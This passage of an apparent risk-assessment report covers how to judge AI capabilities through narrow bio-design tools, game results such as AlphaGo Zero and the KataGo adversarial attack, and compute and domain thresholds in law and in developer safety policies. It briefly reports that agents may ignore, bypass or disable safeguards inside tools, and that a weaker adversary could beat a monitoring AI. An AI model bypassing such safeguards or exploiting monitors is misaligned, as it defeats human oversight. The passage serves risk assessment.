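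The example assumes that P can operate R, an ability that needs its own test. Lee and colleagues tested seven language-model agents on the early stages. The first test, on choosing tools, had 32 questions about what tools do and 29 about design scenarios that involved some risk. Many of the agents scored about 80% on the first set, whether they chose from a list of 53 tools or had to name one themselves. All did worse on the scenarios. Closed models often refused to answer these, but agents that answered nearly everything also did worse. The two sets asked different questions, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of added context alone.

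Lee and colleagues then asked the agents to run two tools that RAND's index had marked as high priority. One predicts how mutations help viruses escape antibodies, and the other designs proteins. The agents could operate both, but most did so inconsistently. They often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes when working without help. Adding biological detail to the instructions didn't reliably improve the results.

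This is evidence only that agents can take the first steps. Lee and colleagues did no laboratory work and didn't check whether the designed proteins would function.

If agents mostly fail at handling data and working alone, general progress will probably fix many of those failures, because software and office work require the same skills. A general index can therefore help in assessing a narrow tool, even though it can't score the tool itself. When general models improve on the index, the assessor should check whether they have also become better at operating the tool.

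Restricting the tool may not be enough. The Frontier Model Forum reports experimental work suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards inside individual tools. It also warns that agents may become able to reproduce parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open software.

### Whether narrow systems are safer

Some researchers see specialisation as a way to make AI safer. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. Together they could do everything people want from a general intelligence, including developing new services, but no single system would both have all the abilities and pursue its own long-term goals.

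Drexler's argument depends on how developers build and train systems. Training a system hard for one task concentrates its abilities on that task. If the task also has a limited budget and a deadline, acquiring extra resources or protecting itself would only hinder the system's work. Developers can test the components separately and control what information passes between them. His example is machine translation, which may require broad knowledge of the world but only produces translations.

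The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, proposed tiers of risk based on autonomy, generality and intelligence, with the greatest risk where all three are high. By that reasoning, a system that is high in only one should be easier to keep safe.

One objection is that narrow systems don't stay separate. Drexler himself expects developers to build broad systems by combining narrow ones, as a self-driving car does with vision and planning. He concedes that linked services might develop unintended, agent-like behaviour, and that people could use advanced services to build dangerous general agents. Zakaria also argues that fixed categories miss risks that appear when people combine technologies.

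The other objection is that one ability can be enough for harm when a person supplies the rest, as Sotala argued about AI in general. A design tool with no goals of its own can produce something dangerous while staying within its task, because its user asked for it. Drexler accepts that AI services could empower bad actors and suggests that other AI services could help detect and defend against them.

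Much of this disagreement arises because people are considering different harms. Drexler's case is strongest for loss of control, where a system has to plan and act against its developers' wishes. It is much weaker for misuse, because people can use the results of a narrow task to do harm. An assessor can reasonably give a narrow tool a low rating for loss of control and a high one for misuse.

### Capability, generality and control

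In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) tried to replace the contrast between narrow and general AI with three quantities: capability, generality and *control*. They measure capability and generality from the curve of success rate against difficulty, much as Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues did a year later. Control is how reliably and deliberately the system acts, not how well people control it.

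One argument is that more capability usually means more risk, partly because people can't fully predict what a system will do in a domain where it is better than they are. This applies to narrow systems too. A protein design tool may have a very limited task and still produce proteins whose effects no expert can foresee.

A system that can do more kinds of task takes longer to check, but at equal capability the more general system can be safer, as the invented system X is compared with Z. Burden and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that their measure of generality doesn't capture whether a system works in very different domains. A tool that solved every protein problem up to some difficulty would count as perfectly general on a list of protein problems.

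To define control, they use a simple grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a pit. The control of agent π is

C(π) = E[H_max − H(μ, π)]

Here H(μ, π) is the entropy of the squares the agent is expected to visit in grid μ, and H_max is its highest possible value. Entropy is high when the agent's movements are spread out and hard to predict. The average covers only grids where the agent nearly always succeeds. Risk is the chance of falling into a pit, averaged over all grids. Burden and Hernández-Orallo argue that more control means less risk, because the agent makes fewer moves off the successful path.

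The argument has a gap because the two averages cover different grids. Suppose an agent goes straight to the goal in half the grids and straight into a pit in the other half. Its control is high, because the measure excludes the grids where the agent fails, but its risk is 50%. Burden and Hernández-Orallo offer the grid as an illustration and report no experiment that tests the claim.

They also say that control makes a system safer only if its goals are compatible with safety. For a design tool, the relevant goals are the user's. A more reliable tool makes accidents less likely in a hospital laboratory, but it is also more useful to someone planning an attack.

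### What it enables, for whom and with what

An assessor should first ask what the tool makes possible that existing tools don't. This includes both new functions and a higher success rate for its designs. If 1% of designs work, and each succeeds or fails independently, a user has to test 299 to have a 95% chance of at least one success. If 10% work, 29 tests are enough. Lee and colleagues expect the risk to rise as tools need fewer attempts. An assessor can measure the success rate on harmless proteins.

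The risk from a narrow system also depends on who has the skill and access to use it. A tool that takes years of training to operate may help a state weapons programme a great deal but a lone novice hardly at all. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra, a RAND researcher, suggests tiered access that would give legitimate scientists the data most easily misused. The article treats open tools and data as the greater concern because companies already restrict many of their own, but it notes that restrictions could slow down science.

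For each kind of user, the assessor should then list what is still missing and who or what could supply it. A novice may need an agent to run the software and a skilled person to do the laboratory work, while an expert may need neither. The assessor should test the tool together with the strongest general model the user could obtain, including open models without safeguards. A better general model can make the result out of date even if the tool has not changed, so each major release of a general model is a reason to repeat the test.

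## Deciding whether a result in a game should change a risk estimate

No harm pathway requires skill at chess or Go, so an assessor could safely ignore most game engines. But people have often treated a machine's victory in a game as evidence about AI in general. After IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an American magazine ran an article titled "Be Afraid" (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019, *Leveling the Playing Field*).

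Whether a result in a game should change a risk estimate depends on what produced it. The source may be an engine that plays one game, a learning method that developers can reuse elsewhere, or a general model that does many things besides play games.

### Engines, methods and general models

Deep Blue ran on hardware that IBM built for chess and judged positions by rules that human experts had written. None of this would have helped it play another game, so its win was mainly evidence about chess.

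DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning algorithm, with almost the same settings, for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a leading engine, after four hours of training. The method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and each copy was still a narrow system. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for shogi can't play Go well.

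*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which, unlike AlphaZero, doesn't need to be given the rules. It learns to predict only what matters for planning, such as the reward and the likely winner. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and beat the previous best program in 42 of 57 Atari video games. The method doesn't directly cover games with hidden information, such as poker.

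| System | What has to happen before it can play a new game | What a win is mainly evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Experts write new rules for judging positions | One game |
| AlphaZero | The developer supplies the rules and trains a new copy from random play | The learning method |
| MuZero | The developer trains a new copy without supplying the rules | The learning method |
| GPT-6 Astra | Someone connects it to the game | The model itself |

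### How AlphaGo Zero learns

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned Go without any examples of human play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a neural network that takes in a board position s and produces two outputs, (p, v) = f(s). The list p gives a probability for each move, and v estimates who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Training repeats the following steps:

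1. The network starts with random weights, so the first games are nonsense.
2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows moves that the network rates highly or that have done well in earlier simulations, until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates its averages for the moves that led there.
3. The program chooses its move according to how often the simulations tried each one. These frequencies, π, are usually a much better guide than p.
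4. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
5. The program adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.
6. If the new network beats the old one in more than 55% of 400 test games, it takes over, and the cycle continues.

In step 5, the program minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, the sum over moves penalises disagreement with the search, and the last term stops the network's weights θ from growing too large.

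In AlphaGo Zero, the search improves on the moves the network suggests, and the network then learns to predict the search's choices, which makes the next search stronger. After about three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

The method needs a perfect simulator because its search depends on the exact position that follows each move. It also needs a clear reward and attempts that can be repeated quickly. If each attempt took an hour, 4.9 million attempts, one after another, would take about 560 years. MuZero only partly removes the need for a simulator. It can plan without being given the rules, but it still learned from 20 billion frames of Atari play.

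Of the dangerous capabilities a similar method might improve, hacking fits these requirements best, because a developer can make thousands of copies of a test network and a program can check whether the model has broken in. Laboratory biology fits badly, because experiments are slow and no simulator reproduces everything that can go wrong in them. Persuasion is somewhere in between, because a model can practise on simulated people, but real people may react differently. A breakthrough in self-play should therefore raise an assessor's risk estimate for hacking more than for laboratory biology.

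### The dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson

AlphaGo Zero revived an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson. Since 2008 they had disagreed about whether AI would "foom", meaning that a single system would quickly become far more capable than anything else.

Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. The program had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better as a result. One company had built it, with a simpler design than its predecessors, whereas he understood Hanson to expect progress to need many specialised components from many companies. And in about two years, Go programs had gone from no match for professionals to far beyond them, without any AI improving itself. Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo wasn't a general AI and that Go is a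 closed system that suits self-play. But he thought that if AI capabilities could only grow slowly and one domain at a time, progress in Go shouldn't have looked like this.

Hanson replied that the question was how fast one system could improve relative to the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science already had many simple tools that far outperform people at narrow tasks, such as sorting lists, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most useful software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and he expected broad AI to need the same complexity. He thought the complexity of the broadest AI systems would be better evidence.

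Neither of them disputed what AlphaGo Zero had done. They disagreed about how much likelier it was if Yudkowsky was right, which is the quantity that matters in Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

Suppose an assessor gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, to the hypothesis that one system will rapidly gain capability across many domains. If a result like AlphaGo Zero's is four times as likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, the odds become 4 to 4, or 50%. If the result is equally likely either way, the chance stays at 20%. These numbers are invented, but Yudkowsky's argument implies a likelihood ratio well above 1, and Hanson's implies one close to 1.

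How much a result should change a risk estimate depends on how many times more likely the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, not on how surprising it is. A result with a 4% chance under the hypothesis and a 1% chance otherwise changes the estimate exactly as much as one with chances of 40% and 10%. Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo, but that alone doesn't determine how much the result should change the estimate.

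The ratio also depends on the hypothesis. Risk assessors often care about a narrower hypothesis than foom, namely that AI could go from poor to superhuman at a single dangerous skill within two years. AlphaGo Zero is much better evidence for this than for foom, and Hanson's reply does little to weaken that evidence, because he accepted that narrow tools can improve quickly.

### Hardware, and what language models added

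A result is less informative about AI methods if a developer got it mostly by using more hardware. Brundage raised this point about the original AlphaGo in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, just before the program's match with Lee Sedol. The largest version used 280 graphics processors and 1,920 ordinary processors, far more than any earlier Go program he knew of. With a single graphics processor, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than the best existing programs, and additional hardware alone raised it from amateur to professional level.

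Brundage also wanted to adjust for data and effort, since AlphaGo had learned from many human games and a team of 15 to 20 people had built it. He concluded that AI research was mostly producing "general approaches for building narrow systems", and that such progress needn't bring general systems much closer.

AlphaGo Zero used no human games, and it played on one machine with four of Google's specialised chips, compared with 48 for the version that beat Lee Sedol. The four chips, which Yudkowsky put first in his list of its achievements, were only what the program needed to play. In training, it played 4.9 million games and spent about 0.4 seconds on each move. If a game lasts about 200 moves, that adds up to more than 12 years of play, so DeepMind must have run about 1,500 games at once to finish in three days.

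Language models have since provided some evidence for each side. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a GPT-4-era review of the debate, concludes that Hanson has done slightly better overall. Yudkowsky had expected better algorithms to matter much more than computing power, but progress came with enormous increases in computing power. Language models also learn from a large share of everything people have written, which is the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did not use.

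But a fairly simple design worked across many domains, which favours Yudkowsky by Hanson's own test. A commenter on the review credits Yudkowsky for this. The reviewer is more cautious, because Yudkowsky did not clearly predict in the original debate that simple designs would generalise so well.

More recent developments also fit both views. Reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check has brought fast gains in mathematics and programming, and it resembles AlphaGo Zero's training more than training on text. But the models still start from human text, and no company has a large lead on Epoch AI's general index.

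### Whether skill at one game is a single dimension

If capability is a single number anywhere, it ought to be within one game. Chess players have long used *Elo ratings*, which, as *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) explains, assume that one number can express each player's skill. In the usual version, the chance that player A beats player B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

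where R is a player's rating. A lead of 200 points gives a 76% chance of winning. The formula can work very well. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185, and AlphaGo Master, an earlier DeepMind program, had 4,858. That gap implies that AlphaGo Zero should win 87% of their games, and it won 89 out of 100.

Elo ratings fail to predict matches when the results form a cycle. Suppose one player always plays rock, another always plays scissors, and a third always plays paper. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. All three players get the same rating, so the formula gives each player a 50% chance of winning any match, even though the outcome is certain. A game without such cycles is *transitive*, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C.

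Most real games are a mixture. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes a system that gives each player two scores, one for skill and one for consistency. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022), which also extends Elo beyond one number, warns that the extra scores can be harder to interpret than a simple ranking, a drawback that capability profiles share.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, mostly affect middling players. In its model, the height of the spinning top represents skill, and the width represents the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The top is wide in the middle and narrow at its upper end because the best players have few weaknesses left for a particular style to exploit.

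Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Roughly, two players can use their moves on half of the board to signal which strategy each is following, then win or lose on purpose according to a fixed table. Nobody would play like this, but the researchers also found a spinning-top shape, with many cycles at middling skill and fewer near the top, in data from nine real games. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports the same shape in human games from two online chess servers. If this picture is right, a single rating should be most reliable for the strongest players.

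In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found an exception in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent that played only against KataGo. They could give KataGo's network any position and see its output, but they couldn't look inside it. The training used less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, and the opponent won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings.

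The opponent that beats KataGo is bad at Go, and most amateurs can beat it. It wins by tricking KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones, a trap that people avoid easily. So KataGo beats the amateurs, the amateurs beat the opponent, and the opponent beats KataGo. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

More thinking time made KataGo lose less often, but it still lost 72% of its games against the attack when it examined 10 million positions per move. Its developer later added examples of the attack to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports a new version of the attack that won 56% of games against the retrained program.

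Czarnecki and colleagues may still be right about play that is close to perfect. KataGo could be much further from perfect than its results against people suggest, and its rating can't settle this because a rating only summarises results against the opponents a system has met. For a risk assessor, this matters most when an AI system has to stop attackers or monitor another AI, because someone who has studied that system may beat it with much weaker tools. An attacker with a low general score may also still be able to harm some targets.

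OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team video game Dota 2, is a similar cautionary example. Canaan and colleagues report that it won 99.4% of its competitive games against the public in 2019, yet one human team beat it ten times in a row. If that team had only a 0.6% chance of winning each game, ten straight wins couldn't plausibly be luck, so it had probably found a weakness in the program.

### Fair contests and dangerous ones

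People often dismiss a machine's win because the contest was unfair. DeepMind's AlphaStar won its first matches against professionals at the strategy game StarCraft II when it could observe the whole map at once, apart from areas that none of its own units could see. After DeepMind made it move a camera around the map, as people do, it lost a live match to one of the same players. OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, received the health of every visible unit as data, whereas a human player has to click on each unit to see its health. Canaan and colleagues conclude that no comparison between a person and an AI system can be completely fair.

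A risk assessor should discount a game result for help that the organisers gave the system, but not for advantages the system would also have outside the game. Speed, precise control and direct access to data may be unfair in a video game, and that matters for judging whether a machine is as intelligent as a person. But an AI system would keep those advantages in a cyberattack, so they are part of the danger. An assessor should discount OpenAI Five's results in Dota 2, however, because it played a simplified version with fewer characters to choose from, and nobody will simplify a real target in that way.

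Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, is the game result most directly connected to a dangerous capability. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Cicero used a language model to write messages and a separate planning system to choose moves. In an anonymous online league, it finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

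Cicero's results in Diplomacy are better evidence about the risk of manipulation than any result in Go, because negotiation is close to manipulation. But Cicero could have won mainly by choosing good moves. To measure its persuasion, researchers would have to keep the planner the same, vary the messages, and see how often other players changed their plans. Diplomacy also gives players a known map, a fixed set of moves and a reason to seek allies, while someone who receives a fraudulent email has no such reason to reply. An assessor should therefore treat Cicero as evidence that AI can bargain within clear rules, and test directly whether current models can persuade people outside a game.

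### General models that play games

A win by a general model is harder to dismiss, because the same model can also write code or answer biology questions. BALROG tests language models on several computer games, including the dungeon game NetHack. In Burnham's component analysis for Epoch AI, BALROG had a weight of 0.27 on the general component, near the top of the range of weights, so models that do well at these games tend to do well on other tests.

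A high score on BALROG, a benchmark of games, may add little to what an assessor already knows. A model with a high capability index is likely to score well whether or not it has some further dangerous ability, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1. A score far above or below what the index predicts is more informative.

ARC-AGI-3 is a stricter test of whether a model can learn something new. Its interactive games have no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. AlphaZero, by contrast, needed the rules of chess and 44 million practice games.

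In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, which differed because of the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model keeps in view.

The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because the standard harness is the same for all of them. The higher score better measures what Astra can do under good conditions, and it is more relevant to misuse if attackers can get or build similar software. The gap of 37 percentage points is useful to an assessor because keeping track of earlier steps is also essential in a long cyberattack, so a better harness might make a model more dangerous there too, with no change to the model. The ARC-AGI-3 results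 can't establish that, but they are a good reason to repeat the cyber tests with the better harness.

### A checklist for game results

Before changing a risk estimate, an assessor can ask four questions about a game result:

1. *Transfer.* Can the same system do anything else, or would the developer have to train a new copy? If only the method carries over, does the dangerous task offer a simulator, a clear reward and cheap repetition?
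2. *Conditions.* What did the organisers simplify or supply, and would the system have the same help in a real attack? Did its opponents have time to study it and look for weaknesses?
3. *Compute.* How much computing power did the developer use for training and for play, and how well would an older method have done with the same amount?
4. *Link to a harm pathway.* Which ability on the pathway did the game require, and could the system have won without it?

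Suppose a developer announces that its new general model has beaten expert players at a 40-hour business simulation. The assessor already knows that the model is good at hacking, and gives a 20% chance that it can also work alone for long enough to attack a network without direction. If the model had never practised the game, the assessor might put the chance of such a win at 60% if the model can work alone for that long and 20% if it can't. The win then raises the assessor's estimate from 20% to 43%, which is a strong reason to test autonomy directly before release.

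If the developer had trained the model on a million rounds of that same simulation, the two chances might be 90% and 80%. The estimate would then rise only to 22%.

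## Setting thresholds

If a threshold uses a general measurement, such as training compute or a capability index, one number determines whether a developer has to do anything. A model can be over the limit for hacking but under the one for biology if each dangerous ability has its own limit.

### One number in law

The EU's AI Act gives extra duties, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, a model can enter this category in two ways:

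- It has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical methods, including benchmarks. Training compute above 10²⁵ operations is enough to presume them.
- The Commission decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

For the second kind of decision, an annex to the Act lists criteria including the model's size, its benchmark results and its number of users. The number of users matters because some harms grow with use. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the EU, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model and gives bias as an example of a risk that depends on how widely the model is used.

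A model below 10²⁵ operations can therefore still come under the rules, but only if someone identifies it. Under Recital 111 (Mishcon de Reya copy), regulators should adjust the threshold over time and supplement it with benchmarks. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The July text still has the original figure.

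California's Senate Bill 53 combines a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a revenue threshold. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the compute count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by moving work to a later stage of training. Every developer over the compute threshold must publish a transparency report, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments.

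Unlike the EU, California has no procedure for covering a worrying model that falls below the threshold. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators excluded such models, and raised the revenue test from $100 million, to answer the bill's opponents. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, a state department will recommend changes each year, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

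### Compute as a trigger

A developer can estimate a language model's training compute before training starts. For the main training run, the usual approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the numbers that the model adjusts as it learns, and the tokens are those in its training text. A planned model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the EU's figure. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, another study for the EU, propose that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to the training run. An auditor can later compare the estimate with records of how many chips the developer used and for how long.

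A capability index cannot give notice before a model exists, because there is nothing to test. Developers can also influence an index by training on the tests. California's law directs the state department to aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify, and compute does well on all three.

Leonie Koessler and Lennart Heim, who is one of Erben's co-authors, had made the case in 2024 that compute was the most suitable measure then available for finding models that deserve scrutiny. But they called it an imperfect proxy for risk and argued that regulators shouldn't use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

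Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, was more critical that year. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, since small new models often outperform much larger old ones. Training compute also doesn't include the computing power a model uses while answering, which can improve its results considerably.

Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A capability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would then take 3.3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2027 and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2028, which is below both legal limits. Cheaper chips would also bring more and more unremarkable models above the limits. A fixed compute threshold can therefore cover too many models and still miss a dangerous one.

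Ranking models by training compute can also put them in the wrong order of capability. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had focused more on the later stages of training, where each unit of compute brought larger gains. This doesn't undermine a filter if both models are above the trigger, but it means that how far a model exceeds the trigger is a poor guide to its danger.

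CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, raises a different objection. It calls the EU's figures "unidimensional quantitative thresholds" and considers them a significant shift from the Act's original design, which was technologically neutral and dealt with AI systems in their context. Rules based on context make sense for something like a hiring tool, but they work less well for catastrophic misuse because an attacker will ignore the developer's intended purpose for the model.

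### A separate limit for each domain

Leading developers set limits by domain in their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, *High* and *Critical*. A model at High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at Critical could open new routes, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development too. In cybersecurity, Critical capabilities include finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI also has research categories for risks that it can't yet measure well enough to track.

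Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the *non-novel* threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. It reaches the *novel* threshold if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A third threshold covers AI research, and a fourth covers models that could sabotage the organisations relying on them.

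Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, comes closest to working back from a harm. Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines a *critical capability level* as the minimal set of capabilities the model would need to do so. Its newer *tracked capability levels* cover significant risks that can arise at lower capabilities.

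| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High and Critical | Non-novel and novel weapons | One tracked and one critical level, which also cover nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | High and Critical | No threshold | One critical level |
| AI research | High and Critical | One threshold | Two critical levels, for accelerating research and for automating it |
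| Manipulation | Not tracked | No threshold | One critical level, marked exploratory |
| Models undermining human control | Research categories only | One threshold | One tracked level |

Risk assessment still needs a general measure of capability even when thresholds are set by domain. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if AI doubles the rate of progress in "aggregate" capabilities. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective compute, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, so a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain. Measuring a doubling requires a scale that defines "twice the progress", and benchmark scores alone don't provide one. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July 2026, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

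### Levels declared in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High. By the time it released Astra in September, OpenAI had rated the model Critical for cyber. Astra's four-point lead over Sol on the general Epoch index would not have indicated that Astra needed different treatment.

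The cyber level had consequences before the release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), early evidence about Astra and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, as having reached its threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons. At the lower threshold, Anthropic's policy calls for protection mainly against individuals and small teams, for example through filters that are hard to jailbreak. At the higher one, the policy calls for extending those protections to more kinds of request, and Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry secure its models against well-funded attackers.

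An assessor can use these declarations to follow one developer's models, but not to rank Astra against Opus 5.5. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so the lack of a cyber declaration for Opus 5.5 is not evidence that it is worse at hacking. Even where two developers cover the same domain, they measure help against different baselines. Google compares its models with a world without generative AI, while Anthropic's example baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best models of 2023. The same model would provide less *additional* help by Anthropic's standard.

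Developers can also turn the same results into different levels. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the security company Irregular, reads a model's level off a curve much as ADeLe does, but suggests using a success rate such as 10% instead of 50%. On an ADeLe curve with a steepness of 1, a model at level 3 by the 50% rule would be at level 5.2 by the 10% rule. Irregular accepts that any such number loses information but thinks decision-makers often need one.

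Developers also differ in how hard they try to get the best performance out of a model in tests. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the testing organisation METR, found commitments on this in only seven developers' policies, although at least 12 explained how the developer would update the policy.

The level a developer declares also depends on how cautious it is. In August, OpenAI announced that it *couldn't rule out* that Astra had reached the Critical level, which is a weaker claim than having shown that it had. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold it used at the time, but described ruling this out as increasingly difficult and "more subjective than we would like". Two developers with the same evidence could easily declare different levels. Anthropic expects developers to differ greatly on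 what counts as good risk assessment, and recommends that outside bodies judge the arguments.

### Using a general measure to decide whom to test

A combined design uses a general measure to determine which models need testing, and tests in each domain to determine what the developer has to do. The California law partly works this way. Compute and revenue determine who must have a framework, and the framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

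Google applies the same idea to new versions of a model. It runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. It then judges whether a later version's capabilities have changed materially by looking at the model's size, its results on general benchmarks and other information. If the change could undermine the case that the risks are acceptable, Google runs another full assessment. It may also use short automated tests of dangerous capabilities to check that the new version is still below the limits.

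Anthropic has also used a general measure. From October 2024, it planned comprehensive testing whenever effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of post-training improvements had accumulated. Its current policy requires a risk analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

This design may leave a dangerous model untested. Suppose a regulator required new tests only after a rise of five points on the Epoch index. Astra's four-point rise would not have triggered them, although Astra was far better than Sol at exploiting software vulnerabilities.

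### How many dangerous systems the trigger misses

The miss rate depends on how strongly the general measure correlates with the dangerous ability. Let X be a system's index value and Y its level of the dangerous ability, both scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then at an index value of x the dangerous ability averages ρx, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). The chance that it exceeds a limit L is

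P(Y > L | X = x) = 1 − Φ((L − ρx) / √(1 − ρ²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z.

Suppose the limit is 2 and a system has an index value of 1. If the correlation is 0.9, the system's expected dangerous ability is 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The limit is then about 2.5 standard deviations above the expected value, and the system has a 0.6% chance of exceeding it. If the correlation is 0.7, the expected value falls to 0.7, but the standard deviation rises to 0.71. The limit is then only 1.8 standard deviations away, and the chance of exceeding it rises to 3.4%. Both correlations are realistic. The first is slightly higher than those for written tests of hazardous knowledge, and the second is close to Epoch AI's median across categories.

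These figures apply only to a system that scores exactly 1. A regulator also needs to know how many dangerous systems a trigger would miss. Of 10,000 systems, about 228 would exceed the limit of 2 on the dangerous ability.

| Index value that triggers tests | Systems tested | Dangerous systems missed, correlation 0.9 | Dangerous systems missed, correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 228 | 94 | 154 |
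| 1 | 1,587 | 2 | 43 |
| 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 3 |

Even if the general index and the dangerous ability have a correlation of 0.9, a trigger set as high on the index as the limit is on the ability misses 41% of the dangerous systems. The trigger therefore has to be well below the index level at which a typical system becomes dangerous, and lower still if the correlation is weaker. At a correlation of 0.7, a regulator who wants to miss only about 1% of the dangerous systems has to test half of all systems.

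A better screening test also reduces the number of missed systems. If a short automated hacking test correlates with the full one at 0.9 and a general index correlates with it at 0.7, screening with the short test instead of the index cuts missed systems from 43 to 2 without requiring more full tests. This is a good reason to add brief domain tests to the general trigger, as Google may do.

Real miss rates could be higher than those in the table. The correlation is often lower among the strongest models than across all models, and a few highly specialised systems can make extreme combinations more common than a normal distribution implies. A developer who trains a model specifically for hacking could also break the correlation the regulator relied on.

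### Weighing missed systems against needless tests

Testing one more system is worthwhile if

chance that it exceeds the limit × cost of missing it > cost of testing it

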